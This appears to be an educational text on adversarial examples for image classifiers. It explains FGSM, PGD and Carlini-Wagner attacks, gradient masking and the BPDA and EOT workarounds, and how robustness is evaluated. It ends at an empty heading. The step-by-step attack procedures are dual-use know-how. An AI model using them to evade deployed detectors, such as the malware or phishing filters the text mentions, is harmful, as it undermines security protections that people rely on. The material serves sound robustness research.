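# Adversarial Examples and Noise Augmentation: Testing and Hardening Neural Network Classifiers

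## What adversarial examples are and what a robustness test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while the correct answer stays the same. The best-studied cases are photographs. An attacker shifts the pixel values of a correctly labeled picture by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the model puts the picture in an unrelated class. The same models also make more mistakes on images that nobody has tampered with but that are degraded by noise, blur or fog. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to either problem, which causes confusion because the two need different tests and a model can do tolerably on one while failing the other completely.

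### An image classifier as a function

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, consists of colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list, $x$, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In a neural network, this function is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and training sets the multipliers, called weights. A final step, the softmax, usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities.

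The loss, $L(x, y)$, measures how wrong the network's prediction for input $x$ is when the correct class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and about 3 when the probability is 0.05. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

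One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, has one entry for each of the 3,072 pixel values, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes it with little computation. So anyone with a copy of the network can find which pixel values to raise and which to lower in any image to push the network towards a mistake.

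### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the phenomenon in deep networks and gave it its name. They took an image $x$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, picked a wrong class $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that class:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l \text{ and } x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

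Here $f$ returns the predicted class, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the change. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class $l$, and searched over the weighting until the network predicted $l$.

They report that this worked for every sample on every network they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, the average change over 64 examples had a root-mean-square size of about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of size 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random Gaussian noise of size 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, still left 51% correctly classified.

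Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial changes aimed at one network can fool others, a property researchers call transfer. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tested each network on adversarial images made for the others. Changes aimed at a network from one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks from the other half, against about 2% on untouched images and 2.2% to 2.6% under noise of similar size. The effect was fairly small until they magnified the changes to size 0.1, which raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size still caused less than 3%. Transfer matters in practice because an attacker with no access to a network can build adversarial examples on their own network and try them on the target.

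*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks on classifiers back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. In 2013 Biggio and others used gradients to evade more complex classifiers, including small neural networks, and showed that the resulting inputs could transfer between models. Biggio is describing his own work here, but the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, also credits his group and Szegedy's with finding the gradient-based method independently in 2013. Biggio's group wanted to know how a spammer or malware author might escape detection, while Szegedy's was studying what networks had learned and expected that changing a prediction would take a visible change to the object or its background.

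Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. They used this idea to derive the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs one gradient where the earlier search needed many. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit network, with some benefit, but each example required a slow search. The faster attack made adversarial training practical because new examples could be generated against the current network throughout training.

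### Norms, budgets and threat models

Without a limit on the attacker the problem is trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, and they state the norm that measures it. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$, the two common norms are

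$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| , \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} .$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image slightly. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An L2 budget limits this length, and the attacker can spread the change thinly across the image or concentrate it in a few pixels.

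The standard L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each colour value change by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11 because values cannot go below zero.

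The standard L2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which allows a different set of changes. A change of that length moves each value by a little over two steps if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values. If it is confined to a single value, it moves that value by 127 steps, far more than 8/255 allows. A change that moves every value by the full eight steps has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A model that resists changes within one of these budgets may therefore fail under the other.

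*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, uses both of these budgets, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. All such values are meant to be small enough that the true class should stay the same anywhere within the budget. What counts as small depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, where each pixel is close to either ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits. It also depends on the scale, so an epsilon is nearly useless without its norm and scale. In one of their demonstrations on a photograph, an epsilon of 0.007 corresponded to a single step of the 8-bit image because that network's software rescaled its inputs differently.

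The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as a malicious program being classified as harmless. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

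A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. Black-box attacks are closer to what most real attackers could do, but evaluators prefer white-box tests because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, and the reverse does not hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on failed defences, gives an example of a complete, testable claim: 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

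### Clean, robust and corruption accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. Corruption accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly after random or natural degradation.

The same classifier can have very different clean, robust and corruption accuracy. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 95 of 100 test photographs right, so its clean accuracy is 95%. A white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255 then follows the gradient for each of those 95 photographs and finds a permitted change that causes an error. One such change is enough for a photograph to count as a failure. The other five also count as failures, because the classifier already gets them wrong and making no change is within the budget. Robust accuracy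 is therefore 0%. Now suppose a tester adds random noise to the 100 originals without using the classifier's weights. The noise is strong enough to show as visible grain, and the classifier gets 60 photographs right, so its corruption accuracy is 60%.

These figures are consistent because a much smaller change than the noise would cause a misclassification in each of the 60 photographs that survived it, but a random draw almost never produces such a change. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness, which is average performance over the degradations an image might meet, from adversarial robustness, which depends on the worst change the budget permits. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. Corruption accuracy can be higher or lower than either, because fog or heavy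 noise changes an image by far more than eight steps.

Hardened models can keep their robust accuracy well above zero. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all tested at 8/255. On average, they had 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Bunzel complains that papers rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, so even the most robust model gives up about six points on clean images.

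Accuracy at a single budget is also an incomplete measure. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the curves of two classifiers can cross, and the one that is more accurate on clean images may lose accuracy faster. Such a curve connects the budget to the original search for the smallest harmful change. If we knew the size of the smallest change that causes an error on each test image, robust accuracy at any $\varepsilon$ would be the share of images for which that size is larger than $\varepsilon$.

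### Data augmentation

Most methods for hardening a classifier are forms of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals, with the same labels. Cropping and mirroring are the standard alterations. The alteration must not change the right answer, so mirroring is fine for a photo of a cat but not for the letter "b", which becomes a "d". Given enough copies, the network learns to return the same class whether the cat faces left or right.

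Goodfellow and colleagues point out that training on adversarial examples has a different purpose from ordinary data augmentation. Cropping and shifting imitate variation expected at test time. Adversarial examples would hardly ever occur naturally, and they go into the training set because they expose a flaw in the model. A trainer can generate crops or copies with random noise without looking at the network, but adversarial examples depend on the current weights, so the trainer has to make new ones as the weights change. Szegedy and colleagues saw this as the appeal of the method, because ordinary augmented copies closely resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training, while a search for errors finds inputs that exploit the network's current weaknesses.

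### What a test can establish

If an attacker finds a harmful change within the budget, the classifier is vulnerable on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running it once on the changed image. If the attacker finds none, either no such change exists or the attack missed it. Suppose a hardened classifier gets 90 of the 100 photographs right and an attack breaks 40 of those. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 50%, so its true robust accuracy, against every permitted change, is at most 50%. A better attack might lower this upper bound to 35%, but no further attack can raise it.

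Every robust accuracy that comes from an attack is therefore an upper bound. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change alters a prediction. If a proof covered 30 of the photographs, the true robust accuracy would be between 30% and 50%. These lower bounds are often far too low, so the leaderboard reports only attacks.

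Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. They call adversarial robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and no number of failed attacks shows that.

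A good result within a norm budget is also weak evidence about attackers who ignore the budget. Carlini and colleagues consider these threat models highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the images.

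## Building an adversarial example with the gradient

Finding the most damaging change to an image within a size limit is easy when the classifier is linear but hard when it is a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues solved the linear case and applied the solution to neural networks, and most later attacks refine their method.

### The linear case

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the score, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The classifier picks one class when the score is above zero and the other when it is below. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the input, the score becomes

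$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta ,$$

so it shifts by $w \cdot \eta$, whatever the image shows.

Suppose the attacker has an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$. Each $\eta_i$ can then take any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. The product $w_i \eta_i$ is largest when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and uses the whole budget. The best change for raising the score is therefore

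$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w) ,$$

where the sign function replaces each positive number by $+1$ and each negative number by $-1$. The score rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which equals $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs with an average weight size of $m$. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts the same change.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the shift in this formula grows with $n$, the number of inputs, as long as the average size of the weights stays the same. The budget limits each pixel value separately, so it doesn't change with the size of the image. Changes that are each too small to matter add up because they all push the score the same way.

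Suppose a linear classifier takes images the size of CIFAR-10's, with 3,072 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. It gives a clean image a score of 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can use each input to shift the score by 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. All 3,072 inputs together shift it by about 0.96, enough to lower the score from 0.5 to −0.46 and change the predicted class. A budget of 5/255 would also be enough. With the same weights but only ten inputs, the 8/255 budget would shift the score by about 0.003.

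If the attacker chose each sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes to the score would cancel. The typical shift would be about 0.017, and flipping the answer would take a shift almost 30 standard deviations from the average. Under an L2 budget, the attacker's best strategy is to change each value in proportion to its weight, which moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$. That length is about 0.55 here, so the standard L2 budget of 0.5 moves the score by only 0.28, too little to change the correct answer.

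### The fast gradient sign method

A network's loss is not a linear function of the image, but over a short enough distance a straight line approximates it well:

$$L(x + \eta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y) .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\eta$, and the second has the same form as $w \cdot \eta$, with the gradient in place of the weights. The reasoning from the linear case then gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

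$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big) .$$

Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work on real networks because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The attack is useful whether or not linearity is the real cause of the vulnerability.

To attack one image with a budget of 8/255, a tester does the following:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss for the correct class.
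2. Run backpropagation down to the input to get the gradient.
3. Add 8/255 to every value whose gradient entry is positive and subtract 8/255 from every value whose entry is negative.
4. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
5. Run the network on the clipped image and check whether the answer is now wrong.

The attack changes a pixel that barely affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly, regardless of the size of their gradient entries. Under an L-infinity budget, leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another.

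In the first experiments, changing each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, too little to see, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one score per class, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That budget is not comparable with 8/255, because Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the images. They also trained logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

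These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were all unprotected. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, warn against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation. They explain that it was meant to demonstrate linearity and that many defences stop it almost completely without being robust.

### Where a single step falls short

FGSM is exact for logistic regression because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere in the permitted box, so one full-sized step reaches the point with the highest loss. A neural network's gradient varies across the box, and the gradient at the original image describes the loss only nearby. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises until the pixels have changed by 3/255 and then falls. A single step of 8/255 may end at a lower loss than it started with, even though a smaller step would have caused an error. *Quadratic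 Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes this weakness to the fixed step size, which leaves most of the permitted region unexplored.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured the effect of FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, at a budget of 2 out of 255. Raising the budget to 32 made almost no further difference. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, by which point the change had made the images unrecognisable to people as well. A larger budget still allows every smaller change, so it cannot make the best possible attack weaker. Accuracy levelled off because FGSM made poor use of the larger budget.

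### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues instead took small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They changed each pixel value by 1 out of 255 per step and clipped the result so that the total change stayed within the budget. Their rule for choosing the number of steps gave ten for a budget of 8. They called this the basic iterative method, and it produced more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48.

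Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used nearly the same procedure but started it from a random point. This version, projected gradient descent or PGD, became the standard attack. Its name comes from optimisation, where the usual aim is to bring a function down. Here the attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. The tester chooses a budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $T$ and a number of starts $R$, and then proceeds as follows:

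1. Add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each value of the original image $x$, and clip to the valid range. This gives the starting point $x^0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Project back into the permitted region: set any value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to the nearest permitted value, and clip again to the range from 0 to 1.
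5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are complete, then check the network's answer.
6. Go back to line 1 with a new random start, $R$ times in all. The image counts as misclassified if any of the runs succeeds.

In one formula, lines 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big( x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)) \big) ,$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection.

With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a value of 120 might start at 125 after the random start. Two steps with positive gradient entries take it to 127 and then to 129, which the projection pulls back to 128. By then the other values have also moved, and the gradient entry for this one may have turned negative, in which case the next step takes it down to 126. FGSM could only have chosen 112 or 128. For an L2 budget, the attacker moves a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient itself, and if the length of the total change exceeds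 $\varepsilon$, the projection shrinks it to $\varepsilon$.

Random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and following the gradient leads to a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist.

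Even so, the settings affect the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks that they had trained on PGD examples and obtained these accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% | – |
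| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

Evaluating with FGSM alone would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. On MNIST, running the attack from 20 starting points lowered measured robust accuracy more than increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 did.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The attacks so far are untargeted and raise the loss of the correct class. A targeted attack lowers the loss of a chosen wrong class $t$ instead, which changes the FGSM formula to

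$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big) .$$

The same substitution works in every step of PGD. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them very alike, and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. For each image, they targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, which produces mistakes such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. This attack made the network misclassify most images, even at small budgets.

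Targeted attacks show the weakness of a single step even more clearly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) tested FGSM on ImageNet, searching for a working $\varepsilon$ with no upper limit. FGSM still reached a randomly chosen class for only 2% of images and the least likely class for none. The iterated version succeeded for 99% and 98% of images, respectively.

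A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, since any image that reaches the target class is also an untargeted success. Yet Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted attack. Lowering the correct class's score and raising a particular wrong class's score are different searches, and they can get stuck in different places. Trying every target takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so ImageNet testers usually try only some of the targets.

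### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and looks for a high loss. Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, which is to find the smallest change that produces a chosen class. For the L2 norm, they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t , \; -\kappa \Big) .$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the network's raw score before the softmax. The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. If "cat" has a logit of 4, "dog" has 1 and the target is "dog", then $f$ is 3. With $\kappa$ set to zero, $f$ stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the optimiser then only reduces the size of the change. A larger $\kappa$ makes the target's logit exceed the others by a margin, which Carlini and Wagner used to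 produce examples that transfer to other networks.

The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser hardly changes the image. If it is too large, the optimiser moves too quickly towards the target class and changes the image more than necessary. In their MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but made larger changes. They therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works.

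They also avoid clipping during the search, since it can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. They write the altered image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and optimise over $w$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. At the end, they round the pixel values to whole numbers on the 0 to 255 scale. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack, in which case they search again, adjusting one pixel value at a time until the attack works.

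For the L-infinity norm, Carlini and Wagner penalise every entry of $\delta$ above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack gets all entries below it. A penalty on only the largest entry does not limit the second largest, so the optimiser swings between the two without making progress.

The attack's strength depends heavily on the choice of $f$. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, and the best produced changes about a third the size of the worst. Cross-entropy, the common choice in earlier work, did badly. When a network is confident, the gradient of its probabilities is tiny near the original image and grows exponentially on the way to the target, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole path. Logits avoid this problem because they change almost linearly along the path.

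Defensive distillation is a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains the network with its logits divided by a constant, 100 in the strongest version, and drops the division at test time. The logits are then about 100 times larger than usual, so the softmax gives the winning class a probability very close to 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero and gives an attack no direction in which to change the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly, and it found an adversarial example for every image.

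On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the L2 attack always produced the randomly chosen target class, with an average L2 change of 0.33. On ImageNet, the L-infinity version could produce any chosen class by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The L2 and L-infinity attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, though never more than a few minutes per image.

A minimum-distance attack finds the distance from each image to an adversarial example, so one run estimates the whole curve of accuracy against budget, while PGD needs a new run for each budget. Later attacks were designed to find these distances with less computation. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), draws each new starting point at half the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example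 found so far.

### Choosing the settings

A tester who runs PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the number of starts and the loss, and decide whether to target particular classes. Mądry and colleagues' strongest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same with three restarts. *DRIFT* (2025) uses 40 steps of $\varepsilon/10$. These settings are more alike than they look, because the steps add up to four or five times $\varepsilon$ in each case. That is enough for a value to cross the whole permitted range, which is $2\varepsilon$ wide, and come back. The 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST add up to 0.4, less than the range of 0.6, which may partly explain why 100 steps did better.

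An attack that runs for too few steps stops while it is still improving. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps to check that it levels off, then doubling the steps to confirm that the result doesn't change. At a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though an attack on one defence needed a million.

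A flat curve can also mean that the attack is stuck. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of attack steps to 100 lowered a hardened CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts on a subset of 1,000 images and measured 52.9% accuracy. Some of that gap may come from the choice of images, but a tester who varied only the number of steps would have concluded that the attack had converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starts.

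If PGD's steps are too small, the attack cannot reach the edge of the budget. Ten steps of 0.5 change a value by at most 5, even if the budget allows 8. A sign of this problem is that PGD does worse than FGSM, which should not happen. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) had this problem with classifiers for cybersecurity data. A reviewer questioned its finding that PGD was the weaker attack, and raising the step size made PGD steadily stronger until it overtook FGSM.

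Steps that are too large make values jump back and forth across the permitted range, and the loss goes up and down instead of climbing. With a step of $2\varepsilon$, every value with a nonzero gradient lands on the edge of its range each time, so the attack tests only extreme points, as FGSM does. *ME-Net* (2019) compared three step sizes on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps each, and found that smaller steps made the attack stronger. Small steps work less well in a short run because they may not move the input far enough.

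Croce and Hein (2020) argue in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that no fixed step size is satisfactory. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, a variant that carries over part of the previous move, at seven step sizes. At every size, the loss levelled off below what they could reach by adapting the step. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks progress at set iterations. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found. Auto-PGD is now part of AutoAttack, the standard test suite.

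The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. Across 43 hardened models, the best fixed setting, momentum with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, lowered this to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed step but replacing cross-entropy with a version of Carlini and Wagner's logit difference gave 50.42%.

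## Making sure the attack is strong enough

A model's accuracy under an attack that stays within the budget is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so any weakness in the attack, including a bug in its code, can only make the model look more robust than it is. In most experiments, a careless mistake makes the researcher's own method look worse, but in a robustness test it makes the defence look better, and the people running the test usually invented the defence.

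Croce and Hein measured how large these errors were in published work. They ran one fixed set of attacks on 49 models and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the one exception, they came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

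### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for an attacker, so the model looks robust when it isn't. Defensive distillation is an example, because its gradients rounded to zero.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model each paper had chosen. They identified three forms of masking and a way to overcome each.

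A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Unstable arithmetic can also shatter gradients by accident. An attacker can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to get the prediction but replaces the rounding with a smooth function during backpropagation. If the defence is a filter whose output closely resembles its input, the attacker can backpropagate as if the filter returned the image unchanged. Each gradient is then slightly wrong but still useful over many steps.

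One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they also used adversarial training. BPDA lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the adversarially trained model less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model was trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not adapt to a stronger one.

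Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random on every run, so a gradient computed on one run is for a different version of the classifier than the next run uses. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step of the attack. One defence resized ImageNet photographs to a random size and padded them with zeros at random positions. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

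Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, each time on the previous output. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.0000000002 of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.25, it grows about five billion times. PixelDefend has this structure. It uses a generative model to make an image look more like the training data before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, and BPDA lowered this to 9%. An attacker can also avoid differentiating through the clean-up step by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, the defence that the researchers broke only partially, used a similar clean-up step on MNIST, and their attack succeeded on 45% of the images.

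The other two papers used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce accuracy below what either paper claimed. They measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' method at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and 15% for a variant of it at a limit of 0.015.

### Warning signs in a results table

A tester can often detect masking without knowing its cause, because it produces results that should be impossible. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

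1. A one-step attack beats an iterated one. PGD can reach any point that FGSM can, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker with full access should never do worse than an outsider. In the thermometer paper, adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
3. A very large budget does not bring accuracy to zero. With no limit on the change, any classifier should fail on every image.
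4. Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses. If 100,000 random changes within the budget include a harmful one, an attack that follows the gradient should have found one too.
5. A larger budget hardly increases the attack's success, although it gives the attacker many more options.

Suppose a research group puts a new filter in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and claims 63% robust accuracy at 8/255, based on these results:

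| Test | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 91% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 48% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 63% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 16/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.5 | 57% |
| Examples made on an ordinary network | 8/255 | 55% |
| 100,000 random changes per image | 8/255 | 85% |
| Every attack at 8/255, combined per image | 8/255 | 41% |

FGSM and the examples from another network both lower accuracy more than PGD does, so PGD is failing on images that have adversarial examples within the budget. Doubling PGD's budget lowers accuracy by only one more point. The clearest sign of failure is that PGD leaves accuracy at 57% with a budget of 0.5. That budget lets the attacker turn every photograph into the same flat grey, which the classifier must assign to a single class. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a working attack would leave accuracy at 10% or less.

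The group has to compare random search with PGD image by image, because the overall accuracies in the table (85% under random search and 63% under PGD) can't reveal whether random search broke any images that survived PGD. If there were three such images, that would be another symptom of masking.

The last row counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. It is lower than the result of any single attack because different attacks break different images. The claim should be "at most 41%", and even that is probably too high, since the only iterated attack in the table doesn't work. The group's next step is to find out what the filter does to the gradient and attack it with BPDA or EOT. A table without any of these signs would not rule out masking, because Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case.

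### AutoAttack

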